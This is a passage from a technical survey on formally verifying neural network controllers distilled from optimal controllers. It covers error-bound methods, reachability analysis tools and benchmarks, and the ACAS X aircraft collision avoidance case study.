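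The teacher may also have no single Lipschitz constant. Its action varies smoothly while the same limits are active in its plan. Where the set of active limits changes, the slope can change abruptly, and with a nonlinear plant the action can jump, for instance when the best plan switches from one side of an obstacle to the other. The theorem therefore requires each state to have a training state that is close enough and in the same smooth region. Dense sampling does not ensure this, because a region can be narrow enough to fit between samples. Alsmeier and colleagues acknowledge that their result depends on this condition. They suggest sampling more densely than the formula requires, but for the reactor they used exactly the computed radius.

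The reactor data rule out large jumps in the teacher's action between neighbouring training states. These states were at most 0.012 apart, so the student's action could change by at most 0.042 between them. The student matched the teacher at both states to within 0.0014, so the teacher's action changed by at most 0.045. The samples could still have missed a thin region between them where the teacher's action jumps and then returns.

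The theorem does not apply on the boundaries between smooth regions. Alsmeier and colleagues assume that these boundaries have zero volume and that bounded random noise with a continuous distribution acts on the plant at every step. The plant then lands on a boundary with probability zero, so they state that the student keeps the teacher's guarantees "almost surely", meaning with probability one. The teacher's proof did not require this randomness. Under a steady disturbance, or none, a plant could in principle stay on a boundary indefinitely. Thin regions are the greater worry in practice, because they have positive volume and random noise can carry the plant into them.

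### Searching for the worst state

For some teachers, an optimiser can find the largest error exactly. If the plant is linear, the cost quadratic and the limits linear, the teacher's action is a piecewise linear function of the state. The output of a network of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero, is also piecewise linear. The difference between the two is therefore piecewise linear, and its size is greatest at a corner of one of the pieces.

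In the lane example, suppose a student copies teacher A up to an offset of 0.5 on either side and then keeps its output constant. The corners are at ±0.5 and ±1. The error is zero at ±0.5 and 0.45 at ±1, which shows without any sampling that the student is within teacher A's margin of 0.6 everywhere.

Larger networks have too many pieces to check one by one. A network with 100 ReLU units has about 10³⁰ combinations of active and inactive units, although many never occur. A mixed-integer program represents each unit by a variable β that can only be 0 or 1. If the unit's input a lies between −m and M, its output z must satisfy

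z ≥ 0, z ≥ a, z ≤ a + m(1 − β) and z ≤ Mβ.

These inequalities force z = a when β = 1 and z = 0 when β = 0. The program encodes the teacher using the conditions that its optimal plan must satisfy, with another 0–1 variable for each limit. The solver maximises the difference between the network's action and the teacher's over all states. It splits the problem into cases and discards every case whose upper bound is below the largest difference found so far. If it runs out of time, its current upper bound on the difference is still valid.

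Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022), in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, applied this to a voltage converter with two state variables. Their teacher's guarantee holds for errors of up to 0.1 in an action that ranges from 0 to 1. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 50 units on 5,000 samples, and the solver found that its largest error was 0.073. The guarantee therefore also holds for the network from every feasible starting state. Alsmeier and colleagues needed 1.2 million training states for their drone, which also has two state variables, but their coverage argument works for nonlinear plants, unlike this mixed-integer program.

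Schwan and colleagues also copied a converter controller that had no built-in error margin. The student's actions differed from the teacher's by up to 0.24. Schwan and colleagues still proved the student stable by checking directly that the teacher's optimal cost falls at every step under the student's actions. The proof covers a smaller set of starting states, which they could only bound between a rough outer estimate and a very cautious inner one.

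### How far exact search scales

Solving time depends largely on the number of 0–1 variables. Schwan and colleagues found that it grew exponentially with the number of units and layers and also rose with the teacher's horizon, because a longer plan has more limits. The number of state variables matters less, because state variables add no 0–1 variables of their own.

Fabiani and Goulart (2021), in *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers*, measured how long it took to find the largest difference between student and teacher for six systems of masses connected by springs and dampers. The systems had four to eight state variables, and the students had 41 to 73 units. Finding the largest difference took between 13 seconds and 35 minutes on a laptop. Adding a second actuator to the smallest system raised the time from 13 to 225 seconds. Computing the teacher's exact piecewise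 formula took 2 minutes for one system and 13 minutes for another, and they stopped the computation after an hour for the other four.

All six students stayed within the tolerated error, but the test was not always demanding. The tolerances ranged from 0.47 to 1.78, while the actuators' actions were limited to between −1 and 1. In the two systems with a tolerance above 1, a student that did nothing would also have passed, since springs and dampers bring the masses to rest without control. Fabiani and Goulart also estimated some of the quantities used to calculate the tolerances numerically, so the tolerances are approximate, although the errors compared with them are exact.

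Staying within the tolerance only guarantees that the masses end up near their target. To prove that they settle exactly there, Fabiani and Goulart also require the Lipschitz constant of the error near the target to stay below a limit. Two of the six students failed this test, one with a constant of 1.49 against a limit of 0.14. Both performed almost as well as the teacher in simulation, so failing the test does not mean a student is unstable.

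A semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem, gives up exactness to avoid the 0–1 variables. Drummond, Duncan and colleagues (2022), in *Bounding the difference between model predictive control and neural networks*, replace each unit with quadratic inequalities that its input and output always satisfy. A ReLU unit, for example, satisfies z(z − a) = 0. They describe the teacher's optimal plan in the same way and look for the smallest constants γₓ and γ such that

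‖π_θ(x) − π_T(x)‖² ≤ γₓ‖x‖² + γ

in every state x of the chosen set. Because other functions can satisfy the same inequalities, the bound may exceed the true largest error, but it can't fall below it. The method also accepts smooth activation functions, which the mixed-integer program above does not.

Drummond and colleagues tested it on a linear plant with two state variables and limits only on the action. They trained ten networks of each size, with 3 to 100 units in a single hidden layer. In every case γ was zero, so the permitted error shrank to zero at the target. The bounds were fairly tight for small networks and became looser as the networks grew. A larger network may therefore match the teacher better but still get a worse bound.

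Schwan and colleagues argue that exact search takes an acceptable amount of time compared with the roughly 500 hours Hertneck and colleagues needed for a 99 per cent claim. The comparison is uneven because those hours covered more than validation, and the mixed-integer program for a linear plant could not have handled the nonlinear reactor.

### Bounding the excess cost for nonlinear plants

Wang and colleagues, whose online step corrects the student's plan, extend optimisation-based checks to nonlinear predictive control by bounding cost instead of imitation error. Let J(x) be the cost of the corrected plan and V(x) the cost of the teacher's best plan. They require

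J(x) − V(x) ≤ η‖x − x_ref‖² + β

for every x in a suitable region around the target x_ref. If the stage cost is at least q‖x − x_ref‖², the shifting argument for predictive controllers gives

V(x⁺) ≤ V(x) − (q − η)‖x − x_ref‖² + β.

If η is less than q, the optimal cost falls whenever the plant is far enough from the target, and the plant ends up in a neighbourhood of the target whose size depends on β. The student's actions can differ considerably from the teacher's, as long as the student's plan respects the limits and its cost is not much higher than that of the teacher's plan.

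To check the condition, Wang and colleagues need a lower bound on V and an upper bound on J. For V, they replace the nonlinear plant equations with looser convex constraints, which cannot raise the cost of the best plan. This bound is valid in every state, and splitting the problem into smaller pieces tightens it. For J, they fit a linear function above the student's cost at 165 random states in each subregion. With 99 per cent confidence, the function lies above the student's cost in at least 95 per cent of that subregion.

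The test case was two connected water tanks, with a horizon of ten steps and a network of 200 hidden units. Without correction, the student's plan stayed within the limits for 38.56 per cent of the 6,372 starting states in the data set. With at most ten correction steps, this rose to 99.92 per cent, leaving about five states without a valid plan. The corrected student took 1.3 milliseconds on average, compared with 140 milliseconds for the optimiser. After 200 rounds of splitting, the computed bound on β was zero over much of the region and positive mainly near the target.

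These results do not yet prove that the tanks stay stable, and Wang and colleagues say that the probabilistic guarantee does not establish closed-loop stability on its own. The theorem requires a valid plan and a valid cost bound in every state of the region, while the sampling step allows exceptions in each subregion. The 1 per cent chance of a bad fit also applies to each subregion separately, so 100 subregions could contain one bad fit on average.

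### Choosing a method

| Method | What it can show | What drives the cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random runs | Most runs stay within the margin, at a stated confidence | Teacher solutions along every run, and the failure rate to exclude | Operating conditions differ from the sampled ones |
| Dense data and slope limits | Every state is within the margin, if the constants and regions are right | State variables, exponentially | The teacher is steeper than estimated, or jumps between samples |
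| Mixed-integer search | The exact largest error | Network units and the teacher's limits, exponentially in the worst case | The solver runs out of time |
| Semidefinite bound | An upper limit on the error in every state | Size of the network and the teacher's problem | The bound exceeds the margin although the true error does not |

When an optimisation method fails, the developer usually notices because it produces no proof. The sampling and coverage methods can produce a wrong certificate that looks complete, because the calculation doesn't reveal an unusual wind or an underestimated slope. Exact search is therefore the best choice for a linear plant and a student with up to about a hundred units. For a nonlinear plant with up to about four state variables, dense coverage can support a claim about every state, though the developer should first test the teacher for jumps. With more variables,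 random runs may be the only practical check.

Random runs are also a quick way to reject a bad student before attempting a proof. A student that exceeds its margin in 5 per cent of runs has a 99 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 90 runs.

After retraining, the developer has to repeat the mixed-integer search on the new student. The developer also needs new random runs, because the old ones are no longer an independent test if the student was trained on their failures. With the coverage method, the developer can reuse all 6.4 million of the teacher's answers and only has to check the new student's training error, which takes one pass through the data, and its Lipschitz constant, which takes a product of matrix norms.

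## Verifying the network together with the system it controls

A student that exceeds its error margin may still be safe, as the overcorrecting student u = −2x was. To prove such a student safe, the developer can ignore the teacher and compute which states the plant can reach under the network's control. This closed-loop verification needs only the network's weights, a plant model, a set of starting states and a bound on the disturbance.

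### Following the reachable set

For a neural network and a nonlinear plant, the exact reachable set is usually too complicated to compute. Verification tools therefore compute an enclosure, a simpler set that contains it. In discrete time, the calculation goes like this:

1. Enclose the starting states, for example in a box.
2. Bound the network's output over the enclosure.
3. Use the plant model to enclose the next states.
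4. Repeat from the new enclosure.

If none of the enclosures touches an unsafe state, every real run is safe up to the last step. The enclosures have to stay small for this to work, and a network with a single neuron shows how they can fail to. Take the student

u = 0.45 − 0.9·ReLU(x + 0.5).

The student copies teacher A exactly to the right of x = −0.5. Further left, the neuron is inactive and the student steers at a constant 0.45. If the vehicle starts anywhere in the safe set, from −1 to 1, its next state lies between −0.85 and 0.40, even in the worst wind, so the student is safe.

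Interval arithmetic, the simplest way to bound a network, computes a separate range for each quantity. Here the neuron's input lies between −0.5 and 1.5, its output between 0 and 1.5, and the action between −0.9 and 0.45. This action range is a correct open-loop property of the network. The plant's term, 1.2x, lies between −1.2 and 1.2. Adding the ranges of the action, the plant's term and the wind gives next states from −2.20 to 1.75. A second step gives −4.32 to 2.65, almost eight times the width of the true range.

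The upper limit of 1.75 combines the state x = 1 with the action 0.45, which the network outputs only when x is −0.5 or less. Interval arithmetic allows this impossible pair because it does not track which action belongs to which state. As a result, the steering adds to the uncertainty instead of reducing it.

Linear bound propagation keeps the action as a function of the state. CROWN, the version that Li and colleagues explain in their tutorial, encloses each neuron between two straight lines. For an input a between −0.5 and 1.5, the ReLU's output z satisfies

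a ≤ z ≤ 0.75a + 0.375.

(The lower line may have any slope from 0 to 1, and 1 works best here.) Substituting a = x + 0.5 gives

−0.675x − 0.225 ≤ u ≤ −0.9x.

Both limits still contain x, so they cancel part of the plant's 1.2x before the calculation replaces x with its range. The next state lies between 0.525x − 0.325 and 0.3x + 0.1. The first is never below −0.85 and the second is never above 0.40, and these are the true limits of the next state.

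In a larger network, CROWN works backwards from the output. At each layer it replaces every neuron with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the weight that follows, until the bound depends only on the network's inputs. It first needs the input range of every neuron, which it can find by applying the same procedure to the layers before it. One backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient. CROWN also has lines for sines, products and other operations, so it can treat the plant and the network as a single function.

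### Keeping track of several variables

A range describes the vehicle's possible offsets completely, but a box around several state variables discards the relations between them. The smallest upright box around a square turned by 45 degrees has twice the square's area. If the plant turns the set by 45 degrees at each of ten steps, and the tool draws a new box each time, the last box has 1,024 times the original area, although the true set has not grown. This is called the wrapping effect. Zhang, Ruan and Xu note in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (2023) that it makes the result loose within a few control steps when a tool bounds the network on its own and passes only the output range to a separate tool for the plant.

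Taylor models reduce this loss. As Le, McCandless and colleagues (2026) explain in *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers*, a Taylor model consists of a polynomial p and an interval I, called the remainder, such that the function's value always lies in p(x) + I. For |x| ≤ 0.5, for example, sin x is within 0.021 of x, so the polynomial x and the interval from −0.021 to 0.021 form a Taylor model of the sine. To add two Taylor models, the tool adds their polynomials and their remainders. To multiply them, it multiplies the polynomials and uses the remainder

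B(p₁)·I₂ + B(p₂)·I₁ + I₁·I₂,

where B(p) is a range that contains all values of p.

The tool writes every state variable at every step as a polynomial in the starting state, plus a remainder. Because all the variables depend on the same starting values, this preserves the relations between them from step to step. The remainders still grow, and when one becomes large, Le and colleagues use shrink wrapping, which absorbs it into a slightly enlarged polynomial set.

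Most plants move continuously, while the network updates its action at fixed moments. In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, Shen and Chou (2026) treat the action as an extra state variable that stays constant between updates. For each short time interval, their tool, DiffReach, builds a polynomial for the motion by repeatedly integrating the plant equation. It then searches for a remainder that another integration maps into itself, enlarging its first guess if necessary. If it finds one, the polynomial and remainder together enclose every possible motion during the interval, including between updates.

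At each update, the Taylor model of the state has to pass through the network. Shen and Chou point out that earlier combinations of Taylor models with CROWN typically convert the state to a box at this point, and so lose the relations they had kept. DiffReach passes the polynomial itself to CROWN. To get a polynomial and a remainder back, it requires the upper and lower lines to have the same slope, which makes the bounds looser. For the one-neuron student, the methods compare as follows:

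| Method | Range after one step | Range after two steps |
|---|---|---|
| True range | −0.85 to 0.40 | −0.67 to 0.22 |
| Interval arithmetic | −2.20 to 1.75 | −4.32 to 2.65 |
| Lines with separate slopes | −0.85 to 0.40 | −0.67 to 0.22 |
| Lines with a shared slope | −0.85 to 0.74 | −0.67 to 0.57 |

The separate lines give the exact range here only because they touch the neuron's curve at the points that produce the extreme states. With many neurons, the range they give is usually wider than the exact one.

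Zhang and colleagues avoid accumulating errors from step to step by treating the state at a given time as a function of the starting state. Their tool, DeepNNC, searches for the smallest and largest values of this function. It simulates selected starting states and uses a Lipschitz constant to bound the values between them. The constant given by their general formula grows exponentially with time. In the lane, such a bound lets a difference grow by a factor of up to 1.2 + 0.9 = 2.1 per step, or about 1,700 after ten steps. DeepNNC instead estimates smaller local constants, so its result is only as reliable as those estimates.

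### Unsafe and not proved

The interval calculated for the one-neuron student extends well outside the lane, although no run of this student leaves the lane. To show that a student is unsafe, the developer needs an actual run that breaks a limit. Verification tools therefore return one of three results: verified, falsified or unknown.

α,β-CROWN, the verifier in the tutorial by Li and colleagues, first searches for a counterexample by gradient descent. If it finds none, it tries a single pass of linear bounds, then divides the inputs into smaller and smaller pieces. It returns "unknown" if time runs out. The reachability tool CORA starts with random simulations. According to Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, it then checks any run that breaks a limit with rigorous bounds, because an ordinary simulation is not a proof of failure either.

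An "unknown" result from one of these tools reveals little about whether the system is safe. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025), which covers an annual competition for the tools, describes two networks that control a double pendulum. CORA could not decide whether the first was safe, but CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved that it was. All three tools found a violation by the second network, named "more robust". Four tools also found a violation by an aeroplane controller trained by behavioural cloning. From one corner of the starting set, the aeroplane leaves its permitted region within seven control updates.

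### Splitting the starting set

If an enclosure is too loose, the tool can divide the starting set and verify each piece separately. Ranges are narrower over a smaller piece, and more neurons need no approximation because they are either active or inactive throughout it.

For the one-neuron student, even interval arithmetic succeeds once the pieces are small enough. It still fails with halves, because the computed next states for the left half go as low as −1.3. With quarters, the computed next states lie between −0.85 and 0.85, inside the safe set. With twelve state variables, however, splitting each into four gives almost 17 million pieces.

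Tools can often avoid this growth. α,β-CROWN splits only the pieces it has not yet verified, and can process tens of thousands of them at once on a graphics processor. It can also split the variable whose range most affects the bound, instead of the one with the widest range. A tool also needs fewer pieces if it encloses each one more tightly. For a pendulum with two state variables in the 2025 competition, NNV used 1,400 pieces and JuliaReach used 12.

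### Proofs with and without a time limit

A step-by-step enclosure covers only a limited time, so a five-second proof for a quadrotor guarantees nothing after five seconds. The guarantee extends to all time if a later enclosure lies entirely inside the starting set. The one-neuron student meets this condition after one step, so the safe set is robustly invariant under its control. For a continuous plant, the enclosures between updates must also avoid the unsafe states.

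A developer can look for an invariant set directly and never compute a long sequence of enclosures. Li and colleagues describe a test with a function V that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. Suppose that for every state in the region and every allowed disturbance

V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ν,

where κ is between 0 and 1 and ν bounds the effect of the disturbance. Then a state with V ≤ ρ leads to another state with V ≤ ρ, provided that ρ is at least ν/κ and the next state remains in the region. For the one-neuron student, V = |x| satisfies the inequality with κ = 0.25 and ν = 0.1. Every set |x| ≤ ρ with ρ between 0.4 and 1 is therefore invariant.

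This test covers only one step, so errors cannot accumulate over time. The hard part is finding a suitable V. An unsuitable V can fail the test even if the student is safe, and in higher dimensions the one-step check may require a lot of splitting.

A verified teacher can help here even if the student copies it poorly. The teacher's proof often provides an invariant set, and the developer can check whether the student also keeps the plant in that set. The one-neuron student differs from teacher B by 0.6 at x = 1, where B allows no outward error, but the difference happens to point inwards, so the student still keeps the plant in B's invariant set. The check is easiest when the set has an explicit formula, such as a barrier function. A predictive controller's feasible set usually has no such formula. The largest safe set from a Hamilton–Jacobi computation is also a poor choice because it often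 leaves no margin at its edge.

### What current tools can prove

The 2025 competition had five tools and twelve benchmarks. Sasaki and colleagues report on the 2026 edition, which kept the same benchmarks and had four tools, without NNV. CORA reached the same verdicts in both years, in similar times. The table shows some of the 2025 results:

| Benchmark | State variables | Control updates | Proofs in 2025 |
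|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | All five tools, in 0.07 to 27 seconds |
| Robot navigation, robustly trained network | 4 | 30 | All five tools, in 2 to 405 seconds |
| Robot navigation, ordinary network | 4 | 30 | CROWN-Reach in 129 seconds, CORA in 423 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | CORA in 30 seconds, CROWN-Reach in 3,485 |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 500 | None for the full starting set |
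| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | None for the full starting set |

Systems with fewer state variables are not always easier to verify. Two tools verified the quadrotor, which has twelve variables, but none verified the docking spacecraft, which has only four and linear equations of motion. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues attribute the failure to the safety limit, which is nonlinear because it allows a higher speed at a greater distance. JuliaReach did verify the spacecraft when the range of starting speeds was halved. For the pole on a cart, the network acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, and each of the 500 updates can add to the error. CORA verified this system only after each starting range was reduced to 40 per cent of its width, which leaves less than 3 per cent of the original volume.

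Training also makes a large difference. The two navigation networks are the same size, but CORA took over 200 times as long on the ordinary one as on the robust one. The robust network was trained on whole sets of states instead of single points, which has a similar purpose to the verification-aware distillation used for the obstacle-avoiding car.

The quadrotor has twelve variables, but the proof covers uncertainty only in its initial position and velocity, because the vehicle starts perfectly level and without rotation. CROWN-Reach divided the ranges of these six variables into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach could not prove the full case, but it proved a smaller one in 11 seconds, with each range reduced to a hundredth of its width and the total volume to a trillionth.

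The benchmark networks are also small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. Among the plants described by differential equations, only a simple vehicle model includes a disturbance, and that disturbance is at most 0.0001. A teacher's proof typically covers much stronger disturbances, so these results don't show that the tools could replace that proof.

The timing of control updates can also change the verification result. In the competition, the network normally holds each action until the next update. The tool immrax instead models the network as reacting continuously, and in that model a pendulum controller that other tools had verified failed to reach its safe range in time. The developer therefore has to verify the system with the update schedule that the real controller will use.

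For speed, DiffReach runs many enclosures in parallel on a graphics processor and restricts its polynomials to a fixed size, which grows with the square of the number of state variables. Shen and Chou computed 100 steps for six coupled quadrotors, with 72 state variables in total, in 0.20 seconds. A single quadrotor with 12 variables took 0.14 seconds. The position enclosures were on average 1.37 times as wide as the ranges found by simulating 100,000 samples. The comparison did not include proving a safety limit.

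The enclosures were looser for a robot arm with ten joints and 40 state variables. The computed range for the hand's horizontal position was 0.84 wide, against 0.48 in the samples, though the true range may be somewhat wider than 0.48. Splitting the starting set into 512 pieces reduced the computed width to 0.74 and raised the computation time from 0.05 to 0.39 seconds.

Long runs remain difficult to verify. With a neural controller on a quadrotor, the median volume of the enclosure was 1.9 times the sampled volume at the original horizon and 18.6 times at five times that horizon. These figures exclude the 42 per cent of runs in which the enclosure became infinitely large. Splitting the roll, pitch and yaw angles into eight pieces reduced that share to 24 per cent and the volume ratio to 6.2. Shen and Chou also name contact between objects as an open problem, because the motion changes abruptly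 when two bodies touch.

Because DiffReach is differentiable, a developer can include the size of the enclosure in the training loss. Shen and Chou trained networks this way and obtained much tighter enclosures with only slightly worse tracking or prediction.

### When to start a new proof

Verifying the student from scratch works best when the network is small and smooth, the task is short and the starting set is narrow. It may then take only seconds. It is also the natural choice when the teacher has no error margin or no proof.

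The student may be easier to verify than an optimising teacher. Le and colleagues analyse controllers that choose each action by a fixed number of gradient-descent steps, and they treat each gradient step as a step of a digital system coupled to the plant. For a controller that plans six steps ahead for a pole on a cart, one component of the gradient is a fraction with 31,158 terms in the numerator and 486 in the denominator. With ten updates per second and eight gradient steps per update, five seconds of operation adds 400 digital steps to the calculation. A network trained on this controller's actions needs only one evaluation per update, which existing tools can bound.

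The teacher's proof is more useful when the plant has to run indefinitely, start from many different states or withstand strong disturbances. The developer then only has to bound the student's error on single actions, and this bound does not grow with the length of the run. Both approaches may be infeasible for a large network, because an exact error bound and a closed-loop enclosure both require analyzing the network.

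The two approaches also differ in what a developer learns from a failure. An exact search for the largest imitation error returns the state where the student's output differs most from the original controller's, and the developer can add that state to the training data. A closed-loop tool that returns "unknown" shows at which step its enclosure first touched the unsafe states. The network may be at fault, but the accumulated slack may equally have become too large at that step, and then retraining on those states would not help.

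## A worked example from aircraft collision avoidance

The ACAS X family of aircraft collision avoidance systems has gone through most of the steps described so far. Its designers computed a controller too large for on-board computers, other engineers copied it into neural networks, and several groups then tried to prove the copies safe. But the teacher is a table that its designers optimised without proving it safe, so even a perfect copy would inherit no safety certificate.

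### How the table chooses an advisory

The US Federal Aviation Administration leads the development of ACAS X, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X. The version for airliners, ACAS Xa, tells pilots to climb, to descend or to refrain from one of these. The version for drones, ACAS Xu, can order turns. Both choose an advisory every second. The advisory "clear of conflict" means that the aircraft need not do anything. The system fails if another aircraft, the intruder, comes within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. This is a near mid-air collision, shortened to "collision" below.

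Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain how designers compute such a table. They model the encounter as a Markov decision process, which gives the probability T(s′ | s, a) of each next state s′ after advisory a in state s. A reward R penalises collisions heavily, and alerts and reversals of direction less heavily. Dynamic programming then repeats the update

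Q(s, a) ← R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

for every state on a grid until the scores Q settle. The sum runs over the next states s′, the maximum is over the next advisory a′, and γ discounts later rewards. In flight, the system looks up the scores for the current state and issues the advisory with the highest one.

The Hamilton–Jacobi recursion assumes the worst disturbance at each step, whereas this update averages over disturbances. A rare manoeuvre that ends in a collision can therefore count for less than the nuisance of an alert. Suppose the penalty is 10,000 points for a collision and 1 point for an alert. If the probability of a collision without an alert is 1 in 20,000, an alert that prevents it reduces the expected collision penalty by only half a point. This is less than the penalty for the alert, so the optimal table gives no alert.

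*Using Deep RL to Improve the ACAS-Xu Policy* (Perotto, 2024) lists other drawbacks of the ACAS Xu table: it is huge, it forces continuous measurements onto an artificial grid, and it handles only one intruder at a time.

### Checking the table against proved safe regions

*Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) examined the ACAS Xa table while it was still in development. For each advisory, the paper identified the situations in which a pilot who follows it will certainly avoid a collision. It could not prove that the table avoids every collision, because two aircraft flying head-on may already be too close for any manoeuvre to help.

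One advisory is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. In their model, the pilot accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity or more until the aircraft reaches that rate, and then climbs at least that fast. The aircraft's lowest possible path is therefore a parabola followed by a straight line. The advisory is safe if an intruder passing below stays more than 100 feet under this path whenever the two aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally.

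Jeannin and colleagues turned these safe regions into formulas. They used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions, to prove that no collision occurs if the encounter starts in a safe region and every new advisory is safe when the system issues it. The formulas give the whole set of safe advisories for each situation, so they form a control envelope. The proof assumes that measurements are exact, that the intruder flies straight at constant speed, and that the aircraft receiving the advisories changes only its vertical speed.

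Using only arithmetic, Jeannin and colleagues then checked whether the table's advisory was in the envelope at each of 648,591,384,375 grid points. They allowed the pilot three seconds to react, during which the aircraft could accelerate up or down at up to a third of gravitational acceleration. At 2.3 per cent of the points, about 15 billion, the table gave an unsafe advisory although a safe one was available. The share was 2.4 per cent when they assumed the pilot reacted immediately.

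The other 97.7 per cent includes points where no advisory could be proved safe, so not all of those points were safe. Because the grid has more points in dangerous situations than in ordinary ones, the 2.3 per cent figure is not an estimate of how often the system fails in flight.

In one counterexample, the own aircraft was climbing at 3,000 feet per minute and would have passed through the intruder's altitude in time. The table issued a "do not climb" advisory, so the aircraft levelled off and collided with the intruder about 20 seconds later. Jeannin and colleagues traced this mainly to inaccurate timing estimates in the table, which the developers began to correct. In another case, the table gave no alert although the intruder was 150 feet away horizontally, 1,000 feet higher and descending. If the pilot climbed during the next second, even the strongest descent advisory then available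 came too late.

The comparison can be too strict, because the safe regions assume the pilot follows an advisory indefinitely. In many counterexamples, ACAS X would have corrected its advisory later. The comparison can also miss failures, because it covers only the grid points. Between those points, the system interpolates the scores and can select an advisory that is not the best at any of the surrounding points. Jeannin and colleagues also left out the adjustments ACAS X makes in flight, for example near the ground.

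### Compressing the table into networks

The table for ACAS Xu's turn advisories was harder to store. Dynamic programming produced hundreds of gigabytes of scores. Removing grid points where the scores varied smoothly still left more than two gigabytes, covering five advisories for each of 120 million states. In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Lopez and colleagues trained a network with about 600,000 parameters to reproduce these scores, which reduced the memory needed by a factor of 1,000.

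Ordinary squared error was a poor training loss because the two best scores are almost equal in many states, so a tiny error can swap them and change the advisory. Julian and colleagues therefore penalised an error more heavily if it made the best advisory look worse or another advisory look better. In states where the table's advisory was a turn, this raised the network's agreement with the table from 72–74 per cent to 90–94 per cent. In 1.5 million simulated encounters with sensor noise, the network did better than the table on their safety and operational measures. They suggest that this is because the network smooths out artefacts of the table's grid.

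An error margin can account for a student network whose steering angle differs slightly from its teacher's. It is of little use here because the networks choose between discrete advisories, and a very small error in their scores can make them advise a left turn instead of a right one.

Later work split the network into 45 smaller ones, which became a standard test for verification tools. In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, Genin, Papusha and colleagues count about 50 safety-related properties that researchers have verified on such networks. One is that the system gives no alert when the intruder is distant and much slower than the system's own aircraft.

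These are open-loop properties. Bak and Tran (2022) explain in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* why such properties do not establish collision avoidance. One property requires a turn whenever the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. A network that alternated between ordering left and right turns every second would satisfy this property, but the aircraft would fly almost straight into the intruder. A proof of collision avoidance has to include the motion of both aircraft and the whole sequence of advisories.

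### Following every encounter forwards

Because some ACAS X systems were not public, Julian and Kochenderfer built two open-source stand-ins, VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS. They computed a table for each system, trained neural networks on the tables, and enclosed the forward reachable set with a method suited to discrete advisories.

The analysis divided the state space into cells. For each cell, the tool ReluVal found every advisory that the networks might give somewhere inside it. The analysis then assumed that any of these advisories could occur anywhere in the cell, and marked every cell that the aircraft might reach one second later. It repeated this step until a collision cell became reachable or the set of reachable cells stopped changing. If the set stops changing and contains no collision cell, the system is safe for unlimited time.

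| | VerticalCAS | HorizontalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| States in the table | 36.4 million | 21.8 million |
| Memory for table and networks | 1.22 GB and 103 KB | 40.6 MB and 442 KB |
| States with the same advisory as the table | 94.9% | 97.9% |
| Cells in the analysis | 653,600 | 74.1 million |
| Time to find the possible advisories | 5.5 CPU-hours | 227 CPU-hours |

Julian and Kochenderfer proved both systems safe under restricted conditions. In the vertical case, the proof required the intruder to fly level and the own aircraft's acceleration to stay within 5 feet per second squared of its nominal value. With a tolerance of 6, the analysis could no longer exclude a collision. The tolerance of 5 covers all the accelerations the designers assumed for climb and descent advisories. After "clear of conflict", however, it covers only accelerations up to 8 feet per second squared, while the design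 model allowed 10.7.

The horizontal proof was more fragile. It covered only the case where the own aircraft flew at 200 feet per second and turned at exactly the advised rates, while the intruder flew straight at 185 feet per second. The aircraft then stayed at least 1,046 feet apart, but allowing slight deviations from the advised turn rates made a collision reachable in the analysis. New networks, trained on a table with a lower penalty for alerts, tolerated deviations of 0.2 degrees per second.

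With a three-second pilot delay, the vertical proof failed. The pilot could still be following an old climb advisory after the network had switched to a descent advisory, and once the aircraft had passed through the intruder's altitude, the network reversed its advisory again. Adding a rule against a second reversal restored the proof. With position errors of up to 5 per cent, the horizontal analysis could not rule out endless alternation between strong left and strong right turns. Because the cells overestimate what can happen, these failed proofs do not show that aircraft using the real networks would collide.

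This type of analysis also treats a one-in-a-billion collision the same as a likely one. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, therefore bound the probability of a collision for networks loosely inspired by ACAS X. For a cell c, the bound is

P(c) = max over a in A(c) of Σᵢ pᵢ · max over c′ in Cᵢ of P(c′),

where A(c) contains the advisories that the networks might give in the cell, pᵢ is the probability of the i-th possible motion after advisory a, and Cᵢ contains the cells that this motion can reach. Cells that overlap a collision have P = 1. The formula always takes the worst advisory and the worst next cell, so it can overestimate the collision probability but not underestimate it, provided the assumed probabilities are right. Smaller cells tighten the bound.

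### Searching backwards from collisions

Bak and Tran attempted a proof for the 45 networks themselves, over their whole range of speeds. The system selects a network using the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft are at the same altitude, which has nine. Each network has six layers of 50 neurons.

The assumptions favour the system. The intruder flies straight, both aircraft keep their speed, the sensors are perfect, and the own aircraft follows every advisory exactly and immediately. A real system has to cope with worse conditions, but it should at least be safe under these.

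Bak and Tran rounded the state to a grid before passing it to the networks, so the networks receive a finite number of different inputs. They then only had to run the networks on each input, instead of analysing them layer by layer. This method works the same way for a network of any size or type.

To avoid running the networks on every grid point, they searched backwards from collisions:

1. Take a small set of collision states and assume a last advisory.
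2. Run the motion backwards by one second. Each advisory fixes the turn rate, so this gives the exact set of states from which that advisory leads to the collision states.
3. Round these earlier states and run the networks on them, once for each of the five advisories that might have come before. Keep only the states in which the networks would really have given the assumed advisory.
4. Repeat from the states that remain.

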